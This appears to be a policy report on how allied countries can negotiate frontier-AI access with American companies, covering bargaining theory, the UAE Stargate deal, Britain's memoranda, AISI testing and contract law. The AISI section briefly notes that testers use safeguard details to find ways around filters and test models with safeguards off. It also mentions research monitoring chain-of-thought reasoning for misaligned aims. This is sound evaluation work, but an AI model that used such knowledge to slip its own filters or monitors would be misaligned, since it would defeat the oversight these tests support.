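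Access to a whole national market is worth more to an AI company than government contracts alone. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that allies should insist on the same commercial terms as American firms get, and that AI companies would benefit from the larger market. It adds that allies should be willing to turn to China if Washington does not offer enough. This threat carries some risk because American officials already treat suspected ties to China as a reason to deny access. Closing the market would also leave the country's own firms with weaker models than their foreign competitors use.

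Testing skill is a smaller asset but a lasting one, because companies need it again for each new model. Britain could therefore stop testing at any time without undoing any work it had already delivered. But companies can manage without AISI, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1. If AISI withdrew its testers in protest, Britain would also lose its own early look at the models.

### Supply-chain inputs

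Some allies make things that the AI industry cannot quickly replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj relays a list that Judith Dada published in the Economist: ASML, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Each is fragile alone, and Dada proposed that the countries bargain jointly.

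OpenAI and Anthropic rent or buy chips that other companies have made with ASML's machines, so a government that restricted the machines would disrupt the whole chip industry to influence one agreement. Washington could also retaliate. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it might attach conditions to chip exports or put pressure on security relationships even in response to a cooperative effort by allies to build their own capacity. Some American export rules already cover chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology.

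Restricting exports of these inputs can also destroy the leverage they provide. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own supply (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The possibility of a restriction may therefore be more useful in a negotiation than the restriction itself. Brookings advises against presenting such inputs as a means of pressure at all, and prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

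### The obsolescing bargain

Bargaining power can shift after an agreement. The economist Raymond Vernon described how this happens to foreign investors in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of American multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes or demand part ownership, and the company will stay as long as staying pays better than abandoning the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In the year his book appeared, Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott.

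The theory fits mining better than manufacturing. In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries and did not find the steady decline in investors' bargaining power seen in mining. A manufacturer can keep its bargaining power by continuing to bring in technology that the host country cannot produce itself.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax, inspect and regulate a company with money sunk in the country more easily than one that serves the country from another continent. A data centre gives the host government this advantage, as a mine does, but chips and related equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost, and the owner replaces them every three to six years. The host's advantage weakens as the chips age, and replacing them may require another American export licence.

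The model itself does not fit Vernon's theory. A government can still sell the ore after a mining company leaves, but a country has nothing usable left if an AI company stops serving it from abroad.

Meanwhile, the country also makes investments it can't recover. Ministries train staff to use the model and rebuild their software around it, and businesses design products that depend on it. After a few years, the company could move its computing capacity to another customer in days, while the country might need a year or more to change supplier. The country would then have less bargaining power than when it made the agreement.

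Because of this dependence, the country could face higher prices, a weaker version of the service, or rationing when the company wants its computing capacity for something else. In the worst case, the country loses access altogether. Leicht observes in *Import Imperatives* that it cannot build up a reserve against this, as it might with oil. He recommends using several suppliers and software that can switch between models, which deals well with price rises. For a complete cut-off, he suggests secure domestic computing for essential uses and a less advanced developer in an allied country as a fallback.

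### Dividing the gain

The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 how to calculate a reasonable division of the gains from a deal. Each side has a no-deal payoff, meaning what it would have if the talks failed. Nash set four conditions for a settlement:

- Neither side could do better without making the other worse off.
- Two sides in identical positions receive the same.
- The units in which each side measures its payoff make no difference.
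- Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen makes no difference.

He proved that only one settlement meets all four. It is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal payoffs. If both sides care only about the expected amount of money and can pay each other freely, they split the gain equally:

*payoff = own no-deal payoff + ½ × (total value of the deal − both no-deal payoffs)*

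Suppose a country wants access to a frontier model for four years. The dollar figures here are invented and in millions. Access is worth 1,000 to the country, and its next-best option, a cheaper model, is worth 400. Serving the country would cost the company 300. If there is no deal, the company will use the same computing capacity for another customer and make a profit of 100.

The deal is worth 1,000 − 300 = 700 in total. The no-deal payoffs add up to 500, so the gain is 200 and each side receives half. The country ends up with 500 and the company with 200, so the country pays 500 for access.

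If the country improved its fallback from 400 to 500, the gain would shrink to 100 and the price would fall to 450. The country would save 50 without using the better fallback.

One fallback for allies is to use Chinese models with published weights. ORF Middle East, a branch of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, says these are now good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price of American models. Leicht objects that they are usually a generation behind, and that Chinese developers may stop publishing them. Building a frontier model would give allies a much stronger fallback, but he estimates that it would cost even a group of countries roughly $500 billion over four years. For most allies the realistic fallback is an adequate model, which helps more in bargaining over office software than over cyber defence, where attackers may have a better one.

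### When the home government may block delivery

Nash's formula can also account for an override, in which the home government stops the company from delivering what it promised. Suppose the chance of an override is 20 per cent, and that after one the country returns to its fallback and the company sells the capacity to someone else. The expected gain falls from 200 to 160, because an overridden deal creates no gain. Each side can now expect 80 more than its no-deal payoff, which gives the country 480 and the company 180.

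If the country pays everything in advance, with no refund, a price of 400 produces this result. On the same assumptions, each percentage point of risk lowers the advance price by one per cent. A country that ignored the risk and paid the original 500 would have an expected payoff of 380, less than the 400 it would have had without a deal.

| Case | Gain to divide | Country's payoff | Company's payoff | Price |
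|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of override | 200 | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| No risk, better fallback | 100 | 550 | 150 | 450 |
| 20% risk, payment in advance | 160 | 480 | 180 | 400 |
| 20% risk, payment on delivery | 160 | 480 | 180 | 500, if delivered |
| Renewal without risk, after the country has become dependent | 400 | 400 | 300 | 600 |

Payment on delivery gives both sides the same expected payoffs as the lower advance price, but it changes which outcome the company prefers. A company that has already received 400 makes 100 if it delivers and 500 if the government blocks it, because it keeps the payment, avoids the cost of serving the country and resells the capacity. Under payment on delivery, it makes 200 if it delivers and 100 if it does not, so it has a reason to argue in Washington against an override.

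A company that must reserve chips or build a data centre may refuse to wait for all its money. Payment in stages is the obvious compromise. If the country paid 125 at the start of each of the four years, an override would cost it at most one instalment. Paying in stages also makes it less important to agree on how likely an override is, which neither side can estimate well from a single precedent, the export control directive of June 2026.

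Stages do not protect the country from its own dependence on the model. Suppose that after four years its officials and businesses rely on the model so heavily that their fallback is worth only 200. The gain from renewing the contract is now 400, and even without any risk of an override, the price rises from 500 to 600 for the same service because the fallback is worse. Money the country spends on keeping a second supplier usable may pay for itself at the first renewal.

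### Britain's uranium

In 1947 Britain held uranium ore that the United States needed and could not quickly get elsewhere. The two countries had bought ore together during the war, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and from 1946 they divided it equally. Britain had no plant ready to use its half, so it stored the ore. The American plants used up theirs, and officials in Washington worried about running short. They needed British agreement to get a larger share.

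The Americans resumed negotiations because of the uranium, but Britain's dependence on American financial aid weakened its position. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, opposed further aid until Britain settled the questions of the uranium and its veto over the bomb, so without a deal Britain would have kept the ore but risked losing the aid.

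Under the modus vivendi of January 1948, the United States received all the Congo's uranium ore production for 1948 and 1949, and could draw on the ore stored in Britain if its programme needed more. In return, Britain got the limited exchange of information that American law allowed. Britain had given up an assured supply of ore for uncertain access to information, but it committed the Congo ore for only two years, so the allocation had to be negotiated again.

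No ally has a stock of anything OpenAI or Anthropic needs that compares with the uranium ore Britain held in 1947. Computing capacity comes closest, because companies are short of it and a country can provide it in instalments. But Britain could simply keep its ore, whereas a country's ability to withhold computing capacity depends on who owns and operates the chips in the data centre.

### Computing capacity in exchange for access

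Leicht has proposed a "compute-for-access" bargain based on this shortage. A country builds data centres that an AI company can use to serve its customers, and in return the company guarantees the country access to its frontier models on the same terms as the American market. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the United States, for example, it would also have to sell it in every country with such an agreement. Leicht thinks a country could ask for this if it offered a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even a 100-megawatt centre typically takes 34 months in Britain, so Britain would first have to build much faster.

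Leicht expects the agreement to give allies an advocate in Washington, because a company that might default on its contracts and lose capacity abroad would lobby against restrictions or ask for an exemption for its hosts. Payment on delivery creates the same incentive in the Nash example. The incentive only works if the contract lets the host withdraw capacity when access stops. Otherwise, the company could keep the data centre and lose nothing.

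His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that companies would be powerless in the emergencies when a country most wanted access. Leicht accepted that computing capacity would not be enough to secure models that a company gives only to selected organisations. He said that allies would also need to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. He limited the proposal mainly to models on general sale. He reasoned that if Washington lets every American business use a model, its security concerns about allied customers cannot be very serious.

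Leicht also argued that the June directive had not breached equal access, because Fable 5 was unavailable to Americans too. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from foreign users. A company that could verify its users' nationality would have had to cut off its allied customers but not its American ones. An equal-access clause would not have prevented this, though it might have made the company fight the directive harder.

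When he gave the interview, Leicht knew of no agreement that contained such a guarantee. A country negotiating the first one could approve one site at the start, and later sites only while the company kept its commitments. The country would then still have something to withhold after the first centre was running.

### The Emirates

The United Arab Emirates hosts OpenAI's first large Stargate data-centre project outside the United States, and it had to bargain with both Washington and OpenAI. The Abu Dhabi campus rests on an agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus is supposed to reach five gigawatts, including one for OpenAI's project, Stargate UAE. Washington had previously restricted exports of advanced technology to the UAE because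 of the country's close ties to China, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025).

The Emirates offered investment in exchange for American permission to buy Nvidia's chips, and the US government held back the chips until it had the terms it wanted. According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, the export licence took months to negotiate, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, grew frustrated that deliveries had to wait until the Emirates had finalised their commitments to invest in the United States.

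The Emirates received less from OpenAI than Leicht's proposal would require. OpenAI said that an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free nationwide, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Even if OpenAI provides this, a free consumer product is not a right to every new model when Americans get it. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates could not ask for much more, because persuading Washington to export the chips was already difficult.

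The division of costs also reverses Vernon's pattern. G42, an Emirati company controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle will operate the centre. G42 probably owns the chips as well, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which puts the capital cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. If the project failed, OpenAI would lose capacity it had counted on, but most of the money already spent would be Emirati. Owning the chips may let the Emirates use them for something else, as far as the export licences allow.

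The host also takes on other burdens and risks. At full size, the five-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain during the war in the Gulf. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive of a state-owned AI company as saying that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", and describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. On 23 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed no capacity in operation and projected 200 megawatts for December, though its latest satellite image was a year old.

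Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has since signed further agreements there on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Emirates can still withhold that money until OpenAI offers firmer terms on access. Once they invest, they would share in OpenAI's profits, but a minority shareholding would not entitle them to a model that Washington had blocked.

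## What governments have signed with AI companies

Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea have made much cheaper agreements with AI companies than the Emirates did. They usually sign a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a statement of intentions that the parties normally word so that it isn't legally binding. Britain signed three in 2025, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and published the texts. Their verbs are the most useful part for an official drafting a new agreement, because a company that "will provide" a model has promised much more than one that "may explore" providing it, even if no court would enforce either promise.

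### Britain's three memoranda

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the first on 13 February 2025. The text is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). In its most concrete project, the two sides "are collaborating to explore" ways to improve how people find government information and services online. They also "intend to deepen" the partnership by exploring opportunities in scientific research, the AI supply chain, support for start-ups and universities, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

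The wording is firmer on security, where DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI. But Anthropic did not promise AISI access to any particular model, or to any model before its release. The government promised equally little in return, only that it would put public needs, privacy and trust first when developing online services with the company.

This memorandum led to a project in which DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. That is a point in favour of signing statements of intent, though Anthropic's competitors might ask whether the memorandum gave it a head start.

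The OpenAI memorandum of July 2025 covers more subjects in vaguer terms. Five sentences in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) list things the parties "may" do. They may work together on justice, defence and education technology, explore a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones (areas where the government encourages data centres), and expand OpenAI's partnership with AISI to include a new programme for sharing technical information. The only things the parties "will" do are collaborate on finding opportunities, identifying ways to deliver infrastructure, and understanding and reducing security risks.

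The OpenAI memorandum uses the word "sovereign" three times, as in "sovereign AI" and "sovereign capability". Narayan, the AI minister, later told a parliamentary committee that sovereign AI means having enough strategic leverage to ensure continuing access to critical inputs (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). By his definition, the memorandum adds little to British sovereignty, because OpenAI did not guarantee a service or computing capacity and did not offer its models' weights.

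Google's memorandum, published on 11 December 2025, is the most specific of the three. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, signed it with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), British scientists "will receive priority access" to the company's latest scientific tools. The memorandum names four, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. Google DeepMind will also give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information with it on signs that AI progress is accelerating.

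The parties did not define "priority". An official would want to know which models it covers, how long before release AISI receives them, and whose requests come second. Priority may not mean that AISI goes first, given the American executive order of June 2026.

Google's commitments on public services are again worded more weakly. It "may offer" engineering expertise, "will explore" a version of its Gemini model for government departments, and "will seek to develop" another based on England's national curriculum. The other party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, not a British company.

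The Google text runs for 36 months from the last signature. The other two have no end date, and none of the three includes a procedure for leaving. All three describe themselves as voluntary and not legally binding, and all leave future government purchases open. The Google text also states that signing will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for a contract, and it creates no financial commitments.

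Terms like these contain very little that a company could breach. OpenAI later backed out of a data-centre project in Britain, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release, without contradicting the wording of either memorandum. None of the three texts deals with an override, which may have seemed remote in 2025.

### Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada

On 1 April 2026, Australia and Anthropic signed a statement of intent that "is not intended to have legal effect" (Australian Government, 2026). It has no end date and no exit procedure. Many of its numbered paragraphs only name areas for future work. The paragraph on safety, for example, lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, but does not specify what either side will provide.

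Anthropic's clearest undertaking is that it "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for companies that build data centres. Britain's three memoranda contain no similar commitment. Anthropic also intends to take steps towards giving Australian industry and researchers access to its infrastructure. In return, it can take part in discussions with the Australian government about energy and infrastructure planning.

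The Australian text rules out preferential treatment in government purchasing, grants and regulatory decisions, and leaves the government free to make similar arrangements with other companies. Three weeks later, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Microsoft that opens in almost the same words.

A company can promise more in its announcement than in the document it signs. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic said it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations and share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models. The signed text does not mention joint evaluations. The Australian industry minister was more cautious in his announcement, which referred to "options for future collaboration". An official who wants joint evaluations should ask for them to be written into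 the agreement.

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The public has only the title, the date and a short description, published in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). Under the memorandum, the two sides will exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the abilities, limitations and risks of their models. The description does not include access to the models. Anthropic presented the memorandum as a step towards shared international standards for evaluation.

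South Korea's science ministry signed a broad agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, covering public services, training and support for start-ups. The ministry also expected Korean companies to find business abroad through OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and OpenAI Sign MOU*. In May 2026 Korea became the third country to join GTAC, an OpenAI security programme, while still seeking a place in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security consortium, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*.

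The Korean AI Safety Institute signed its own memorandum with OpenAI in June. The two will share methods and benchmarks for testing models in high-risk fields and develop tests suited to the Korean language and society. They left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks, according to DigitalToday. OpenAI had already signed with the American, British and Japanese institutes, according to The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

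On 17 June, five days after the US export control directive, Anthropic (2026) announced a memorandum with the Korean science ministry. In DigitalToday, the ministry described plans to evaluate models and autonomous agents, look for AI vulnerabilities in areas such as finance, and share information on cyber threats, but it mentioned no assurance about access. Korea may have raised the directive in private, but neither side announced any promise from Anthropic in reply.

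Canada also signed an agreement with a domestic AI developer, Cohere of Toronto. Two ministers made the agreement in August 2025 to help build "Canada's AI ecosystem and internal AI services", in the words of the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). It is no more binding than the others, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. Washington has much less direct power over Cohere than over Anthropic because Cohere's home government is Canada's, but Cohere's models are less capable than those of the leading American companies.

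### AISI's testing agreements

None of the memoranda describes how AISI tests models. AISI does this testing under separate voluntary agreements with the companies, and the government does not appear to have published the terms. Outsiders rely on statements by AISI, the companies and ministers.

UK AISI's testers get more access than ordinary customers. AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for ways around it much faster. AISI has also tested models with the safeguards switched off, which shows what a model could do if someone got past them.

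In return, the companies learn about flaws they have missed. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing their models (Hansard). This exchange is more substantial than any in the published memoranda, and it helps explain why companies give AISI access though no law compels them to.

Much less is known about timing. AISI receives some models before release, but no public statement sets a minimum number of days before release. A tester with two days can run a set of prepared tests, while one with several weeks can also investigate the results and check whether the company's fixes work.

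The government has been reluctant to identify the companies. In January 2026, Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google had given it to Gemini 3. He refused to give a running commentary, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Hansard. In July he told Parliament that AISI had received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, eWeek reported. He did not list xAI or Meta. AISI missed Mythos 5.1 less than two months later, so his answer is better read as an account of past practice than as a guarantee.

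Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models. He spoke of Britain's long relationship with the United States and said he was confident of access "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", according to The Indian Express. He did not cite a right under any agreement with a company. Britain seems to have recovered its access through diplomacy.

AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced on the same day as DSIT's. According to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two will share data and ideas and publish jointly. Their first subjects include AI's effect on the economy and how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is pursuing the wrong aims. In Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac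 and Larter (2025) describe the focus as "foundational security and safety research". Joint research gives AISI's staff a working relationship with the company's scientists, but it does not promise them access to the next model.

The US government also relies on voluntary agreements for its testing. In 2024 the American AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar testing in May 2026. The Next Web noted that the arrangement has no basis in statute. The American testers are nevertheless in a stronger position than AISI, because the companies know that the Commerce Department, which runs the testing, can also send them an export control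 directive.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain also has a memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, with the US government, which could supply the legal authority that companies cannot. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit, and it covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced investments of £31 billion alongside it.

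The AI section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* consists of what the American and British governments "intend" to do. They plan joint research programmes, shared computing for scientists, policies that encourage innovation, and exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to work towards best practices in measuring models, better understand the most advanced ones, and exchange staff.

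The United States did not commit to letting American companies supply their models to Britain or to exempting Britain from export controls. The text also does not specify which country's institute tests a new model first. When the White House reportedly delayed British testing in September 2026, Britain had no clause it could cite in objection.

Like the company memoranda, the deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Its exit clause is clearer than theirs. Either government can end it by written notice, and if the two governments cannot agree on a date, it is expected to end 180 days after the notice.

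The memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, and does not specify how much progress is enough. The United States therefore did not need the exit clause when it suspended work on the technology deal in December 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Britain first had to make progress on trade, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Kirkwood identifies the disputes as British rules on American farm products, online safety regulation and digital taxes, none of which concerns frontier models.

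The suspension embarrassed both British ministers and Google. In its memorandum that month, Google had committed to supporting the goals of the Technology Prosperity Deal. The accompanying press release from DSIT (2025) claimed that the deal had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone.

In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the deal had been suspended, and Narayan replied that the government looked forward to "resuming work" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Talks tentatively restarted in February, mainly on nuclear power and a joint fusion summit (CNA, *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). The Financial Times's sources said that the AI and quantum parts were not moving, according to a summary of the story by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*СМИ*, 2026).

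The deal also provides for a ministerial working group to set priorities and oversee the work, due within six months of the memorandum taking effect. The group is the nearest modern equivalent to the Combined Policy Committee of 1943. When the minister was asked in June 2026 about progress in setting it up, he or she mentioned only continuing "ministerial-level discussions", according to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

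Kirkwood reports that by late October the revival was still partial and companies had abandoned some of the linked investments. Washington was threatening 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Britain's digital tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was willing to discuss the tax but would reportedly replace it only once an international alternative was in place.

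Britain may therefore have to give up tax revenue to restart a non-binding agreement that does not promise it any models. American pressure on an unrelated subject recalls the uranium talks of 1947, but Britain had ore to bargain with then.

### The agreements against the six elements

The table compares these agreements with the six elements of the nuclear agreements. Its entries for Japan, South Korea and AISI's testing rely on public descriptions, so any unpublished text could contain more.

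| Agreement | Access | A say over use | Secrecy duties | Joint body | Something in return | Authority in US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, 2025 | Joint research; no models promised | None | None | None | Work on public services | None |
| UK–OpenAI, 2025 | Possible information sharing | None | None | None | Possible role in data-centre zones | None |
| UK–Google, 2025 | "Priority" access for AISI and scientists | None | Personal data only | None | Help with research data and automated laboratories | None |
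| Australia–Anthropic, 2026 | Technical exchanges; possible access to infrastructure | None over models; some over data centres | None | None | A voice in infrastructure planning | None |
| Japan–Anthropic, 2025 | Exchange of testing methods | None reported | Unknown | None reported | Japan's own testing methods | None reported |
| South Korea–OpenAI and –Anthropic, 2026 | Testing methods; cooperation on evaluations | None reported | Unknown | None reported | Korean-language expertise | None reported |
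| AISI testing | Models before release, with non-public tools | Advice only | Some in practice; terms unknown | None reported | Reports of vulnerabilities | None reported |
| Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | Shared computing for research; no models | None | Shared practice on research security | Working group planned | British research; in effect, trade concessions | None |

The agreements differ mainly in the access they give. AISI's testers get the most valuable access, under terms that are not public. The Google memorandum ranks second because it at least names some of the tools and sets a time period.

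No government obtained a say over how a company or the United States uses a model. AISI can report a dangerous flaw, but the company decides what to do about it. Britain had much more control under the 1943 Quebec Agreement, which required its consent before the United States used the atomic bomb against another country.

At first, the US government did not restrict AI as it had restricted nuclear technology after 1946. When Kyle signed with Anthropic in February 2025, Washington was not stopping the company from showing its models to British testers, so an agreement could work without special authority. The directive of June 2026 showed how quickly that can change. Australia had signed ten weeks earlier, and its agreement gave it no protection against such an order.

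### Are the agreements worth signing?

Critics complain that the agreements are empty and that the public cannot see what they produce. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan named none in his reply, which is recorded in Hansard. He referred to the published texts and gave examples of current work: Anthropic's assistant for GOV.UK, OpenAI's collaboration with the Ministry of Justice, and AISI's research with the companies. The examples are real, but without agreed targets Parliament cannot tell whether the companies have done what the government expected.

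Kirkwood objects that Britain gains too little from these deals and may weaken its regulation to get them. She describes Keir Starmer's government, which signed all three memoranda, as having relied largely on American investment for growth. The memoranda give her objection only limited support, because none commits Britain to change a law or spend money. The Technology Prosperity Deal supports it better, because Washington has openly tied progress to British concessions on trade.

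Parliament has also had trouble examining AISI. The Business and Trade Committee complained that it asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when its members would be away. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still sufficient. Another MP urged ministers in the Commons in May 2026 to move beyond non-binding agreements to enforceable international standards. The minister answered that existing regulation covers AI where people use it and that AISI had put Britain at the forefront internationally, according to Westminster Brief.

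Ministers' best defence of the voluntary approach is AISI's record. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that its access to models before deployment was "unparalleled globally", and that he saw no reason to think a statutory footing would improve it. He also argued that static regulation may be a poor fit for a fast-moving technology. AISI missed Mythos 5.1 about six months later, though a British statute might not have prevented that.

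Speed is another advantage. Britain signed with three leading companies in ten months, whereas it waited twelve years after the 1946 Act for a lasting nuclear agreement. A non-binding text also lets a government learn what a company offers before committing public money, then hold a competition open to other companies. The procurement clauses in the British and Australian memoranda preserve that option.

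The memoranda also let a country deal with several companies at once. Narayan told the committee that a country gains leverage by securing enough of the critical inputs, then diversifying its suppliers "so that you can bargain effectively", and finally building some of the technology itself. Signing with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fits the second step and should help Britain if one of them raises its prices or loses interest. It helps much less against an override, because all three companies have the same home government.

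## Which agreements bind a company in law

A company cannot sign a treaty, so a government that wants an enforceable promise from it needs a contract. A government can also impose duties by statute, without the company's consent. Contracts and statutes can both bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but neither binds the US government, and an American export ban will usually excuse the company from supplying what it promised.

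### Why a company cannot make a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) applies to written agreements "concluded between States" and governed by international law. A 1986 convention covers treaties made by international organisations. Neither covers agreements with companies, regardless of the company's size or the rank of the minister who signs.

In 1952 the International Court of Justice considered whether a contract with a company could also be a treaty with the company's home government. Iran had cancelled a British company's oil concession in November 1932, and Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. With the Council's help, Iran and the company agreed on a new concession in April 1933. Britain sued after Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. The Court held that Iran had accepted its jurisdiction only over treaties and conventions made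 after September 1932. Britain argued that the 1933 concession qualified because it was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments.

The International Court of Justice, in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), rejected the argument that the company's oil concession from Iran was also a treaty, and decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. It called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to the contract, although the British government owned most of the company's shares. The League of Nations' part in the negotiations did not make the contract a treaty.

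The Court also pointed out that Iran could not claim from the British government anything the company owed Iran under the contract. An ally that signs with Anthropic is in Iran's position, with the United States as the home government. If the US government stops Anthropic from delivering, the ally has no claim against the US government under the contract.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro* suggested that a contract of international significance might count as a "convention" even if the two governments had not both signed it, but the majority's view has prevailed.

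### Memoranda and promises to negotiate

Under English law, a contract needs sufficiently certain terms, something of value from each side, and an intention to create legal relations. Courts judge that intention from what the parties wrote and did. They presume that businesses dealing with each other mean to be bound unless the parties clearly state otherwise.

In 1925 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that an English paper manufacturer could abandon an agreement with its American distributor without paying damages, because the two had called it an honourable pledge and excluded it from the courts' jurisdiction. The manufacturer was still liable for orders it had already accepted, because each order was a separate contract. Britain's memoranda with AI companies work the same way. The government cannot sue Google over the "priority" access in its memorandum, but if a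 ministry buys a Google service, the purchase is an ordinary contract.

A statement of company policy is also weaker than a promise. A Malaysian mining company told a bank that its policy was to keep a subsidiary able to pay its debts. The subsidiary collapsed owing the bank £10 million. In 1989 the Court of Appeal held that the parent owed nothing, because it had stated its current policy but had not promised to keep it. AI companies publish many such policies, for example on how they test models before release.

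Governments often sign a memorandum hoping to negotiate a contract later, but English courts are reluctant to enforce a promise to negotiate. The leading case, *Walford v Miles* (1992), concerned the sale of a family business. The Walfords had offered £2 million for the company and its premises. In March 1987 Miles agreed by telephone to end talks with other buyers if the Walfords' bank confirmed it would finance the purchase. The bank did so, but Miles sold to a rival at the same price. The Walfords claimed the business was worth £3 million and that they had lost the difference.

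The House of Lords rejected this claim, leaving them with £700 for wasted expenses. Lord Ackner reasoned that each side in a negotiation may pursue its own interests, including by threatening to leave. A court could not tell whether someone had a proper reason for leaving, so the promise was too uncertain to enforce.

He did accept that a seller could bind itself, in return for something of value, not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period. Miles's promise failed because it had no time limit. A government could therefore pay an AI company to reserve computing capacity for 90 days while they negotiated. The company would break the contract if it offered that capacity to another customer in that time, but it could still refuse to make a final agreement.

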